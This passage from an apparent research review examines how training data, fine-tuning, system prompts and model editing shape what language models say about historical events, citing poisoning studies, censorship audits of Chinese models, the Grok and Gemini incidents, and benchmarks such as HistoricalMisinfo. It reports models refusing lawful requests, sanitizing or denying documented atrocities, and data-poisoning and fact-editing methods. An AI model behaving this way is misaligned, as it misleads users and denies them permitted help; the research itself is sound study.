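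Two experiments come closer to testing whether poisoned data changes a model's beliefs, because they needed no trigger phrase in the prompt. Yiming Zhang, Javier Rando and colleagues (*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, 2024) tried to make models prefer one product to another or get a factual comparison wrong. Poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining data had a measurable effect that survived fine-tuning. Daniel Alber and colleagues (*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, 2025) replaced 0.001% of a corpus with about 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation, and harmful answers rose by 4.8%.

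False text can therefore change what a model asserts, at least in the fairly small models these teams could afford to train. It is unclear how far this applies to the Pravda network. If its 3.6 million articles a year averaged 500 tokens, they would total 1.8 billion tokens, about 0.01% of a corpus of 15 trillion. That is about a tenth of the rate in the first experiment and ten times the rate in the second. But the articles cover many subjects in many languages, and nobody outside the companies knows how many get through the filters.

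No one seems to have published an experiment in which they added a false account of a historical event to a training corpus and then asked the finished model about it. Such a test would need events with different amounts of truthful coverage, since the number of competing documents probably matters most. Adding truthful documents should work as well as adding false ones. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, and his colleagues have found that fact-checking articles in the training data may greatly improve models' answers.

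## How fine-tuning and developer instructions change accounts of the past

A training corpus usually contains several accounts of the same event. After pretraining, a model can continue a massacre survivor's memoir, a government white paper on the massacre or an encyclopedia entry about it, but it doesn't yet have a standard account of what happened. Fine-tuning and the system prompt largely determine which account users get.

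### How examples and ratings select an account

Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning. People or other AI systems write good answers to many thousands of questions, and the model trains on these answers with the same next-token prediction as before, so it becomes more likely to produce similar text. If the examples are brief and calm and often end by noting that views differ, the model will probably describe the massacre that way too, even if none of the examples mention it.

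Next comes preference optimization. The model writes two answers to a question, and a person or an AI system picks the better one. In one common method, developers train a separate reward model to predict these choices as a score, then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. A penalty keeps it close to its starting point. If π<sub>0</sub>(y) is the probability of answer y before this stage, r(y) its score and β the strength of the penalty, the ideal result of the training is

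π(y) = π<sub>0</sub>(y) · e<sup>r(y)/β</sup> / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities of all answers add up to 1. The table applies this to three kinds of answer about the massacre, with invented figures.

| Answer | Score | Before | After (β = 1) | After, with a weaker penalty (β = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the perpetrators and the death toll | 0 | 50% | 18% | 4% |
| Mentions "tragic events" without these details | 1 | 30% | 29% | 16% |
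| Declines to discuss the subject | 2 | 20% | 53% | 80% |

Nobody in this example has to think the detailed account is false. Raters may find it upsetting, or their guidelines may favour caution on violent subjects. The account becomes rare but never disappears completely, because the formula multiplies its old probability by a positive number. (Real training only approximates the formula.)

### Facts that a model has learned but does not volunteer

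*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) tested how much knowledge remains in two Qwen3 models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The researchers wrote 90 questions on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests and the treatment of Uyghurs, and listed more than 1,500 facts that good answers might include. Across ten answers to each question, one of the models gave 26% of these facts. After the researchers fine-tuned it on examples of honest answers on unrelated subjects, it gave 73%. These examples contained none of the missing facts, so the model must have learned them earlier.

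This kind of test helps show whether an omission comes from the corpus or from later training. If a filter had removed every document about an event from the corpus, training the model to be honest could not restore that information. The team chose questions that the models sometimes answered correctly, so the result is little evidence about subjects they always refuse to discuss. Another limitation is that the list of facts came from an OpenAI model, although a Google model checked it.

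Fine-tuning on ordinary chat examples made the answers more truthful as well. A company that adapts such a model for customer service might therefore restore part of a suppressed account without knowing it. Another round of training could presumably suppress it again, also unintentionally.

### Which stage moves a model's stances

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked when models' stances changed during fine-tuning. They trained four small models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families and, at intervals, asked them 550 questions on eleven topics such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, neutral or opposing.

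Example answers had a large, early effect that depended on which examples were used. When one Llama model trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, its probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration rose by 38 percentage points. The probability came close to its peak within the first 9% of the training steps. When the same model trained on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, neutrality rose by only 1 point and support for immigration by 15. The datasets' makers wanted to teach models to follow instructions, not to change their answers on immigration.

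Preference optimization with two standard datasets then changed much less. Bhatia and colleagues describe the effect as minimal, which fits most of their results, but one method still raised the share of supporting answers on climate change by 27 points. They attribute the generally small effect to the datasets, in which the preferred and rejected answers mostly take the same position and differ in style or length, so the ratings provide little signal for changing the model's position.

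To check this explanation, the team made 9,453 pairs of opposing answers. Training on these pairs with direct preference optimization strongly amplified a stance the model already leaned towards, and moved the model partway towards a stance it had rarely taken. Another method, which penalizes departures from the starting model more directly, had very little effect. *The political preferences of LLMs* (Rozado, 2024) had already shown that training on a modest amount of politically slanted example answers could move a model to a chosen place on the political spectrum.

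The experiment starts after pretraining, so it can't show how much of a stance was present before fine-tuning. Ceron and colleagues found that most models' political stances already matched their training data before any fine-tuning, and that the match persisted afterwards. Both findings can be true if pretraining sets a model's initial stance and fine-tuning on example answers then shifts it by an amount that depends on the examples.

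Bhatia and colleagues tested questions of value, such as whether a country should stop immigration, and excluded purely factual ones, such as how many people died in a camp. Their results make it plausible that example answers also determine how neutral a model sounds about the past, but nobody seems to have followed a historical fact through fine-tuning in this way. A neutral answer is reasonable for a question about abortion, but the same neutrality would produce false balance if it carried over to the question of whether a documented genocide took place.

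### Refusals in Chinese-origin models

Models from companies in China are the best-studied case of political restrictions on model output. Chinese rules from 2023 require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", and outsiders have long documented which subjects the government censors.

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. They drew the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, blocked pages of Chinese-language Wikipedia and events that had been censored on social media. They asked each model each question 100 times. The table gives the results for questions in Chinese. "Completely inaccurate" means that an answer did not convey the key parts of the correct one.

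| Model | Refused | Completely inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan (2023) | 60% | 8% |
| DeepSeek (2025) | 36% | 22% |
| Ernie Bot (2023) | 32% | between 8% and 22% |
| ChatGLM (2023) | 10% | 8% |
| Five models from the United States | 0% to 3% | 6% to 10% |

Users can tell from a refusal that something is missing, but some of the inaccurate answers gave no such sign. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. Another answered a question about internet censorship with the statement that the government manages the internet in accordance with the law. Ordinary errors must account for some of the inaccuracy, since the American models were completely wrong about as often as BaiChuan and ChatGLM, but they are a less convincing explanation for DeepSeek's rate of 22%.

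Pan and Xu considered whether Chinese training text could explain the refusals. If it did, the same model should refuse much more often in Chinese than in English. The models did refuse more often in Chinese, but this difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. That gap shrank on 30 less sensitive questions, including some about historical events that people in China can discuss publicly. General differences in technology or customer demand would probably have affected those questions too.

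For a stricter comparison, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity in matched versions that differed only in the city names and the word for the government. Four Chinese models refused 86.1% of the English requests set in China, 24.0% of those set in a foreign democracy and 28.5% of those with a fictional setting. If the models were just generally cautious, they would have refused at similar rates in all three settings.

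Chinese models also refused requests to help organize people more often (59.7%) than requests to help express an opinion (32.6%). They refused more than half of the requests to organize people in support of the government. This pattern resembles that of China's internet censors, who tolerate some criticism but remove posts that could bring crowds together. The models were less selective than the censors, though, since they refused 42% of requests that criticized the government without organizing anyone.

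These requests were about present-day political activity, so the percentages can't be applied to questions about history. But researchers could easily adapt the design by writing matched questions about soldiers killing protesters in Beijing and in other capitals, choosing events with the same kinds of details in the historical record, and comparing the answers.

### From refusal to reframing

Counting refusals misses answers that appear complete but present an event in the government's terms. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, 23% of the Chinese models' answers in Chinese avoided the request without refusing it outright, for example by pointing the user to official channels, compared with only 2% of their answers in English.

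DeepSeek's models show similar results. *R1dacted* (2025) tested the company's general model, DeepSeek-V3, on 10,030 prompts that had triggered censorship in DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. V3 refused only 0.48% of them, mostly prompts about the Tiananmen massacre, but responded to 12.92% with template-like text that was positive about China and did not answer the question.

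*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara, 2025) compared R1's reasoning with its final answers on 646 topics that Chinese censors had suppressed. The system blocked 12 topics (1.9%) entirely. For another 72 (11.1%), the reasoning mentioned the topic but the answer contained none of its keywords. Historical events were among the three most affected groups, though that group had only 19 topics. Keyword counts are a crude measure because an answer can discuss an event in other words, but none of the 20 unrelated comparison topics produced this pattern.

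Reframing also appears when a question contains no sensitive name. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025) turned 1,200 news stories into general questions without names, dates or places (*Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1*). DeepSeek-R1's answers contained Chinese state propaganda most often in Simplified Chinese (the script of mainland China), less often in Traditional Chinese, and almost never in English.

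The clearest evidence of a change over time comes from models that interpret images. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested nine such models, including four successive releases from Alibaba, in Chinese and English, mostly with photographs. They counted an answer as state-aligned if it advanced the Chinese government's narrative contrary to the documented record. One such answer described the column of tanks near Tiananmen Square in 1989 as a military parade that conveyed "grandeur and national pride".

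| Model | Released | Refused | State-aligned framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | August 2024 | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | January 2025 | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | September 2025 | 2.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | November 2025 | 4.6% | 33.0% |

A company that reported only refusals could present the newest model as more open than the oldest. A keyword search for refusals would also have caught fewer than 5% of the state-aligned answers.

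The cause of the increase is less certain. The four models differ in size, and the last has a new architecture. Newer models may recognize more of the pictures, and a model can't reframe a picture of the tanks unless it recognizes them. Their answers were also about four times as long, which left more room for an official phrase. Yang and colleagues relied mainly on an AI judge that found fewer than half of the cases that most of their human experts identified. The judge may have caught a larger share of cases in the newer models because they endorsed official positions more openly.

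Some of the images concerned living dissidents or the status of Taiwan, so the figures don't measure historical accounts alone. Where the images show past events, the rise in state-aligned framing fits the definition of historical drift, because no new evidence about those events explains it. Tests to separate such a change from chance need more controls than this comparison had.

### R1 1776 and the attempt to reverse the training

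In February 2025 the AI search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a modified version of DeepSeek-R1 that anyone could download. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how Perplexity made it. Experts listed about 300 topics that China censors, and a classifier found 40,000 prompts about them. Perplexity produced a factual answer with reasoning for each prompt, then fine-tuned R1 on those answers.

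Perplexity tested the models on 1,000 prompts. The original censored about 85% of sensitive queries, and the new version censored none. Scores on language and mathematics tests hardly changed. DeepSeek-V3 censored about 73% in Perplexity's test, far more than in *R1dacted*, so these rates evidently depend heavily on the prompts and on what counts as censorship.

Perplexity promises "unbiased, accurate, and factual information" on its *R1 1776* page. The test measured whether answers were evasive or sanitized, which covers only part of that promise, since a model can discuss Tiananmen freely and still get the death toll wrong. Perplexity also ran the test itself, with an unspecified mix of human and AI judges.

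Perplexity's training examples contained facts about the censored topics, unlike those Casademunt and colleagues used for honesty training, so the result can't show how much of that information was already in R1. It does show that a company can replace one standard account with another with some fine-tuning. The same procedure would work with 40,000 government-approved answers.

The reversal may also be less complete than it appeared. According to Casademunt and colleagues, *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) found that even "decensored" models still made refusals in line with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Apparently, a habit such as refusing can remain in a model's parameters after it is suppressed, just as a fact can.

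### System prompts and the Grok incidents

An operator can rewrite a system prompt without retraining the model, and can undo the effect just as quickly by deleting the new words.

On 14 May 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts, including some about baseball. The phrase refers to a discredited claim of an organized campaign to exterminate white South Africans. The next day xAI said that someone, whom it did not name, had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt early on 14 May, telling it to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, require a review before anyone changed them, and monitor answers around the clock.

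That same week, Grok answered a question about the Holocaust with the figure of six million Jewish dead, but added that it was "skeptical of these figures without primary evidence". Historians have ample primary evidence, including Nazi records and population statistics. TechCrunch reported that Grok later attributed the answer to a "programming error" on 14 May and linked the error to the unauthorized change.

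That explanation came from the chatbot itself, and Waddington's tests with other models showed how unreliable such explanations are. The timing fits, but an instruction about South Africa would not obviously affect an answer about the Holocaust. The prompt xAI published suggests another possible cause, because it told Grok to be "extremely skeptical" and not to defer blindly to "mainstream authority or media". This instruction, perhaps meant to encourage independent thinking, could easily lead Grok to doubt a figure that every mainstream source gives. A single reply isn't enough to settle the question, because Grok might have answered differently on the next run.

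In July, Grok praised Hitler in several posts. People who read its published prompts noticed a recently added instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and xAI removed it. A few days later, xAI apologized and blamed a code update that had been active for 16 hours. The update had added outdated instructions, including one to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering, so Grok gave extremist replies to extremists' posts. The published prompts had helped outsiders look for a cause, but by xAI's account they did not fully explain what happened.

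In November, Grok wrote in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz had been designed for disinfection against typhus, a standard claim of Holocaust deniers. It later posted a correction, and Paris prosecutors added the answer to an existing investigation of X. Here too, the answer alone doesn't show whether it came from an instruction, from training or from the posts in Grok's context.

### Gemini's images of the past

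An earlier case shows how a reasonable aim can distort history. In February 2024, users of Google's Gemini asked for pictures of German soldiers from 1943 and of the founding fathers of the United States. Some pictures showed Black and Asian people in Nazi uniforms, and others showed founders who were not white. Within days, Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people.

Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, said the company had tuned Gemini to show a range of people. Image generators had tended to depict doctors and lawyers as white men, which Google wanted to avoid. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Raghavan said the model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and had started to refuse harmless requests.

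This could happen without anyone at Google having a view about the German army, because the company's goal for pictures of people in general also applied to pictures of people in the past. Users noticed quickly because almost everyone knows roughly what a German soldier looked like in 1943. If a similar adjustment to text softened the account of a lesser-known colonial war, far fewer readers could tell.

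### Editing or removing single facts

Researchers have also developed ways to change one fact without retraining the whole model. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues treat part of a model as a store that maps a subject to what the model has learned about it. They find the layers that matter most for a fact, then slightly change the parameters there. In their best-known demonstration, the edited model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome and wrote new sentences consistent with that location.

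Editing one fact in a model, however, often leaves related facts unchanged. Roi Cohen and colleagues found this when they tested the usual editing methods in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023). A model edited to name a different commander at a massacre, for example, might still describe the original commander's trial for it. A historian could look for such contradictions. Akshat Gupta and colleagues (2024) found that after many edits a model gradually lost earlier edits, and then abruptly lost much of its general ability.

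Removal, which researchers call unlearning, aims to make a model behave as if it had never learned something. Developers might want to remove private addresses or copyrighted books. Often, the information seems to become hard to reach without disappearing. Vaidehi Patil, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal (2023) deleted facts from a model with an editing method and still recovered them in 38% of attempts.

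These methods could be used to falsify history very precisely, but there is no public evidence that a company has used them for this in a released chatbot. Fine-tuning and system prompts are simpler, and one sentence in a prompt can be enough to change what a chatbot says about the past, as happened with Grok.

### Intention, side effect or law

A model's account of the past may change because someone intends it to, as when an employee tells a chatbot what to say about South Africa. The change may also be a side effect of another aim, such as harmlessness, neutrality or diversity, or a law may require it. The model's answers can look the same in all three cases, so identifying the cause requires other evidence.

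| Evidence | If someone intended it | If it is a side effect | If a law requires it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which subjects change | Those named in an instruction | Anything that resembles the target, such as all graphic violence | Those the law or regulator treats as sensitive |
| When they change | After a decision inside the company | After new training data or a new safety or style rule | After a law or order, probably at several companies |
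| What documents show | A prompt or rating guideline that names the event | A different goal, with no mention of the event | Rules, audits, filings or notices from a regulator |

For Chinese models, there is unusually direct documentary evidence of government involvement. Companies must submit many AI services for a security assessment before release. Pan and Xu quote a report by the Chinese internet regulator on a 2025 campaign, after which companies such as 360 improved their blocking of politically sensitive content. ChatGLM, which came out before the rules took effect in August 2023, refused far less than later Chinese models, which suggests that regulation may have played a part. But ChatGLM's academic origins may also explain the difference, and Pan and Xu say their study can't establish that regulation caused the refusals.

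The categories overlap in practice. A company that obeys a censorship law intends the result, and one that fears a fine may restrict more than the law requires, which Liu and colleagues think might explain why Chinese models refuse even mild criticism. They can't rule out two other explanations, training text from state media and safety training that spread to political subjects. They could rule out that the models can't tell criticism from organizing, because three of the four correctly classified 95% of the critical requests as not organizing anyone.

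The best evidence would come from saved copies of a model before and after each stage of its training. If an account changes between two copies, and the training material used between them never mentions the event, the change is probably a side effect. Running the same copy with and without the system prompt would test the prompt's effect separately. Bhatia and colleagues could compare stages because they had trained the models themselves. For commercial models, usually only the developer can make this comparison, and even the developer would need the rating guidelines to know what people intended.

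### The developers' case for caution

Developers have good reasons to be careful about contested history. Their models make mistakes, and a confident error about a massacre can insult survivors or inflame a current conflict. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could also give one company's opinions more reach than any newspaper has. When historians or citizens legitimately disagree, describing the main positions is often better than choosing one. Some developers try to measure how well their models do this, and Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic scored its Claude models 94% for political even-handedness on its own evaluation.

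Treating political views even-handedly is a different goal from describing the past accurately. A model can reasonably set out both sides of a political question, such as whether a state should pay reparations for a massacre, but who carried out the massacre may be a matter of record. A cautious answer about the massacre would give the documented facts, the range of credible death tolls and the points on which historians disagree. An answer that leaves out the perpetrators to avoid offence is sanitized, even if its tone is balanced.

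Yang and colleagues call an open refusal an "honest signal", since the user learns that the chatbot won't answer and can look elsewhere. Training a model to refuse less can make its accounts worse if evasive but fluent answers replace the refusals.

Developers who defend their caution as a general principle should be able to show that they apply it consistently. American models don't fully meet this standard either. Liu and colleagues wrote matched requests, and four American models refused 22.9% of those set in China and none of those set in a foreign democracy. The refusals may be meant to protect people, since organizing a petition in Beijing can be dangerous. That reason doesn't apply to most questions about what happened there in 1989, although even asking can be risky for someone in China.

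## What models now say about contested events, and how that is scored

Before scoring a model's answer about the past, someone has to decide what a good answer would contain. That is easy for the date of a battle. For a contested event, the scorer has to distinguish a historian who has revised a standard account from a propagandist who has falsified one, and a question that historians dispute from one that a government wants people to think they dispute.

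### Revision and distortion

Historians often revise their accounts, so a model's answer can differ from the textbook without being wrong. *All History Is Revisionist History*, an essay from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), treats disputes over interpretation as inherent in historians' work. In *Historiographic Revision and Revisionism*, the philosopher Aviezer Tucker (2008) gives three good reasons for revising an account. New evidence can make the old account less probable. Later events can change what seems significant, as when the September 2001 attacks gave historians a fuller sense of what American support for Afghan fighters in the 1980s had led to. Historians can also come to judge the same events by different values.

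A model's changed answer can be a justified revision even without new evidence, so anyone checking whether it is justified has to look for new interpretations as well as new sources.

Revisionist historiography, in Tucker's sense, can also involve new values or a new sense of what matters, but evidence has no effect on it. Holocaust deniers claim that a conspiracy forged the documents, built the camps and found people to play the survivors. Tucker explains this by "therapeutic values", which lead people to judge a claim by how it makes its audience feel. A claim may relieve guilt, for example, or give a nation an ancient epic. Historians have these values too, but they put the evidence first. Tomáš Masaryk, who led the Czech national movement and became Czechoslovakia's first president, helped to expose supposedly ancient Czech poems as forgeries, although they were useful to his cause.

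Tucker treats the German historian Ernst Nolte as a borderline case. Nolte accepted the evidence for the Holocaust but presented Nazism partly as a response to Bolshevism, which shifted some of the blame onto the Bolsheviks. Tucker thinks this causal argument is weak but doesn't call it fabrication. By this standard, a model can report Nolte's view as a disputed interpretation, but it would distort the record if it presented that view as what historians generally think.

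Tucker separates real disagreement from manufactured doubt by looking at who agrees. Jewish and Gentile, German and British, left-wing and right-wing historians all accept that the Holocaust happened, while its deniers are Nazis or Nazi sympathizers. When a large and varied group agrees without coercion, the agreement more likely comes from shared knowledge than from shared bias.

Historians of different backgrounds give different death tolls for the Holodomor, the famine in Soviet Ukraine in 1932 and 1933, and disagree about whether it was genocide. A good answer reports both disagreements. The claim that the West invented the famine has no such range of supporters, so an answer that treats it as one of two respectable positions creates false balance.

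Tucker's test is weaker for omissions. Trouillot found that historians with very different politics left the Haitian Revolution out of their books, so even a varied group can miss the same event. The test also needs enough historians who are free to disagree, and some countries have had few. A reviewer of Tucker's *Our Knowledge of the Past* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews found its account of historical disagreement less compelling than other parts of the theory, and objected that Tucker still separates facts from values. That separation is hard to maintain when scoring answers, since the choice between "massacre" and "incident" involves both.

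### How an answer with no false sentence can fail

Researchers mostly score answers in one of two ways. They compare the answer with a reference narrative, a written account of the event, to see which facts the two share and whether both give them similar weight. Or they list the core facts and count how many the answer includes.

Ulloa, Zucker and colleagues (2025), in *From prosthetic memory to prosthetic denial*, wrote nine yes-or-no questions about the Holodomor, based on claims that deniers make. Their expected answers, with the range of death tolls the team gives, supply most of a checklist. Suppose a chatbot gives this invented answer to a question about what happened:

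"In 1932 and 1933, Ukraine went through severe agricultural difficulties. Harvests fell short during a rapid reorganization of the countryside, and many people lost their lives. Ukrainians still commemorate the victims every November."

| Core fact | In the answer? |
|---|---|
| Many people in Ukraine died in 1932 and 1933 | Yes |
| The dead numbered in the millions (3.9 to 7 million) | No |
| People caused the famine, not nature | No |
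| Stalin knew about it | No |
| Ukrainians were not free to leave the starving areas | No |
| The famine affected Ukraine differently from other Soviet republics | No |

A fact-checker would pass every sentence, but the answer includes only one core fact out of six. Nobody in it does anything to anybody. If x<sub>i</sub> is 1 when the answer includes fact i and 0 when it doesn't, and w<sub>i</sub> is the importance of that fact, the score is

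S = Σ w<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub> / Σ w<sub>i</sub>

With equal weights, the score is 1/6, or 17%. If the human cause counts three times as much as any other fact, the score falls to 1/8, or 12.5%. Ulloa and colleagues also ask whether "genocide" is the right word and expect the answer to be yes. That question is better left off a list of core facts, because historians who accept everything in the table still disagree about it.

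A checklist shows which facts are missing, and two people who use it should get nearly the same score. But it favours long answers and can miss false balance. An answer could include all six facts, add that many people consider the famine a Western invention, and still get full marks. Comparing the answer with a reference narrative might catch this, but the score then depends on what one writer thought was central to the event.

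Good checklists also take a lot of work. *Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents *ProHist-Bench*, a test based on the Chinese imperial examinations. Its 400 questions needed 10,891 scoring criteria, or about 27 each. Even the best of the 18 models tested struggled with the complex research questions.

*Poli-Bias* (2026) swaps the countries in a question and compares the two answers, so it needs no reference text. In one pair about the recruitment and abuse of children, the model discussed whether the acts could amount to genocide when Azerbaijan was the aggressor, but didn't mention genocide when Armenia was. The method is good for finding omissions because each answer shows what the model could have included in the other. It suits legal hypotheticals better than real events, where the facts differ between the countries. A single pair of answers might also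 differ by chance.

### HistoricalMisinfo

HistoricalMisinfo, the dataset behind *Do LLMs Rewrite History?*, is the broadest test of distortion in models' accounts of history. It covers 500 events from 45 countries and regions, and more than half of them date from 1945 to 1990. Each event has a factual summary and a revisionist one, which follows a version that a government or movement has promoted. For the Kyshtym disaster of 1957, for instance, the factual summary says that a waste tank exploded and spread radiation across the Urals, and that the Soviet authorities hid it, while the revisionist summary describes at most a small industrial accident.

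A language model then wrote eleven prompts about each event. They asked for:

- an answer to a plain question
- a textbook chapter
- a structured data record
- a newspaper article
- a correction of a newspaper article
- a social media post
- a commemorative speech
- arguments for and against a claim
- a museum label
- a policy brief
- a fact check

Five models answered all 5,500 prompts. Three AI judges compared each answer with the two summaries, and an answer counted as non-factual if at least two judged it not to match the factual summary. The team also ran a second set of prompts that pushed for the revisionist version.

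| Model | Non-factual, neutral prompts | Non-factual, revisionism requested |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-3-mini | 10.6% | 83.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.9% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 21.4% | 96.3% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 31.6% | 96.9% |

The judges also graded the non-factual answers to neutral prompts on a four-point scale. Depending on the model, 0.8% to 4.2% of these answers presented the revisionist version as true, and 71.5% to 86.3% were sanitized or falsely balanced. GPT-4.1-mini mostly sanitized, while Grok-3-mini leaned more towards false balance. The remaining answers, which made up almost a quarter of the total for Qwen3-32B, were mostly factual with small flaws, so some answers labeled "non-factual" still include the core facts.

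Non-factual rates varied greatly with the form of the request. They were highest for social media posts, museum labels, debate arguments and commemorative speeches, and lowest for fact checks, data records and textbook chapters. Length is probably part of the reason, since a post had to fit into 280 characters. The debate prompts called for one paragraph in favour of a claim and one against, but under the grading rules an answer counts as falsely balanced if it gives opposing views without saying which is correct. A model could therefore fail by following a neutral prompt.

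One of the paper's examples is also doubtful. The prompt asked for a museum label about a significant industrial accident in the Soviet Union in 1957, but didn't name the Kyshtym disaster. The model made up a dam breach that killed hundreds of people. This is a bad answer, but it looks more like a guess than Soviet propaganda.

The HistoricalMisinfo judges are instructed to penalize only answers that understate the scale of an event, and not to fail an answer for giving a higher death toll than the reference, so an exaggerated figure would pass. Ulloa and colleagues treat exaggeration as an error too, and expect models to reject the claims that four million people died at Auschwitz and that more than ten million died in the Holodomor. They are right, because historical fidelity requires accuracy in both directions, and HistoricalMisinfo is therefore better understood as a test for downplaying.

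The results by country need even more caution. Iran had the highest non-factual rate, 52.7%, but all 55 answers were about the same event. Fourteen of the 45 countries and regions have only one event, and seven countries account for 84% of the dataset. Guinea's rate of 38.4% is more reliable because it comes from 50 events. It fits the team's suggestion that models do worse where good documentation in English is scarcer. Germany (11.4%) and Russia and the Soviet Union, counted together (12.2%), had much lower rates, although their governments' falsifications are among the worst in the dataset.

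The team left out Turkey because other cases already represented genocide denial, and included only two events for the United States. The paper acknowledges that no professional historians took part and that most of the sources were in English or came from Western scholarship. The team also tested only medium-sized models, so the range from 10.6% to 31.6% isn't an estimate for the leading chatbots.

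### Does obeying a request count as a failure?

The prompts in the second set told models, for example, to write from a patriotic perspective or to defend a country against false accusations. *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* calls the results a systemic failure of robustness, which seems too broad.

A model that writes propaganda at a user's request has not misled that user. A teacher might want a Soviet official's denial of the Kyshtym disaster for pupils to critique, and a novelist might need one for a character. But other people may read the text without seeing the prompt, especially if it is a social media post. And some users who ask a model to "expose the truth" already believe the revisionist version and will take the answer as confirmation.

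The kind of text a user asks for is a reasonable basis for deciding when denial counts as a model's failure. Readers expect a patriotic speech or one side of a debate to take a position, but they expect a fact check, a textbook chapter or a data record to be accurate. A model that writes denial into one of these factual texts fails at historical fidelity, even if the user requested it. An overall rate for all eleven kinds of text combines both cases, so the figures from 80.7% to 96.9% mainly show how easily people could misuse these models.

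The neutral prompts matter more for people who want to know what happened. In *The Mnemonic Paradox*, Makhortykh (2026) uses the term "routine Holocaust distortion" for misrepresentation that ordinary requests can trigger without anyone asking for it. It could affect many people. In 2025, Makhortykh and Victoria Vziatysheva surveyed 1,000 people each in the United States and Germany, and 18.6% of the Americans and 12.7% of the Germans said they had used chatbots to learn about the Holocaust.

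### Disputed inventions in twelve languages

The audit by Guey and colleagues, which included the question about the radio, tested more recent models, such as GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.3. The researchers gave each of the eleven models 1,380 prompts about the 21 disputes, repeated each prompt five times, and coded 75,896 answers.

The models did fairly well at acknowledging disputes. They presented the credit as openly contested in 60.5% of answers. In another 34.9%, they put one claimant first but named a rival or mentioned the dispute. Only 4.6% of answers treated one claimant's credit as settled and left out everyone else.

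That last figure is probably too low for ordinary use. More than four-fifths of the prompts named two claimants, as in "Who invented the radio, Popov or Marconi?", and so supplied a rival's name, which a user who has never heard of the rival can't do. When a prompt asked only who had invented something, 11.2% of the answers left out all the rivals, compared with 3.1% when it named two claimants.

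The rate also varied between disputes. It was 0.8% for the radio but 23.6% for insulin, where the Canadian Frederick Banting is much better known in English than the Romanian Nicolae Paulescu. Across all disputes, the rate was 11% to 12% for Grok 4.3 and Qwen3.6-plus, and 1% to 2% for two other models. Part of this gap comes from answer length, since models that write short answers name fewer people.

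The language of the question changed which claimants appeared.

| Claimant | Associated language | Named when asked in it | Named when asked in other languages | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popov (radio) | Russian | 85% | 48% | +37 |
| Bi Sheng (printing) | Chinese | 98% | 79% | +19 |
| Santos-Dumont (airplane) | Portuguese | 81% | 66% | +15 |
| Reis (telephone) | German | 65% | 51% | +14 |
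| Meucci (telephone) | Italian | 89% | 83% | +6 |
| Newton (calculus) | English | 100% | 100% | 0 |

Answers in the language associated with a claimant were slightly shorter on average, so longer answers don't explain this. In a statistical model that accounted for length, commemoration and the claimant's prominence, asking in the associated language multiplied the odds of a mention by 1.8. That would raise a 50% chance of a mention to 64%. The researchers included magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) as a control because its main claimants are all associated with English. As expected, language made little or no difference there.

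State-controlled media may contribute to the effect in Russian or Chinese, but they probably don't explain why models mention Santos-Dumont more often in Portuguese. Guey and colleagues suspect that text in each national language has a broader influence. They tested one possible measure, the length of the claimant's Wikipedia article in that language, but it explained little of the effect.

People who ask in English reliably hear about the Wright brothers and Newton but less often about rivals from elsewhere. This is less satisfactory than telling a Russian speaker more about Popov, which isn't necessarily a fault.

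*A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History* (2025), a smaller audit, found a similar pattern for political history. Answers in every language agreed almost perfectly on Ottoman rule and on the Holocaust in Romania. But on a statement about Transylvania's population, Hungarian answers scored only 0.38 for agreement with the overall consensus, on a scale from 0 to 1, and Russian answers about the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu scored 0.15. The consensus was among models and languages, so a low score means that an answer was unusual, not necessarily that it was wrong.

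### Atrocities in Ukraine and elsewhere

*High-Risk Memories?* tested what ChatGPT, Bing Chat and Google's Bard said about Second World War atrocities against Jews, Poles and Ukrainians in Ukraine. The researchers wrote 74 questions and based the expected answers on work by Western and Ukrainian experts. They asked each chatbot every question in English, Ukrainian and Russian, which gave 666 answers. Two people coded the answers by hand and agreed closely on the quarter that both checked.

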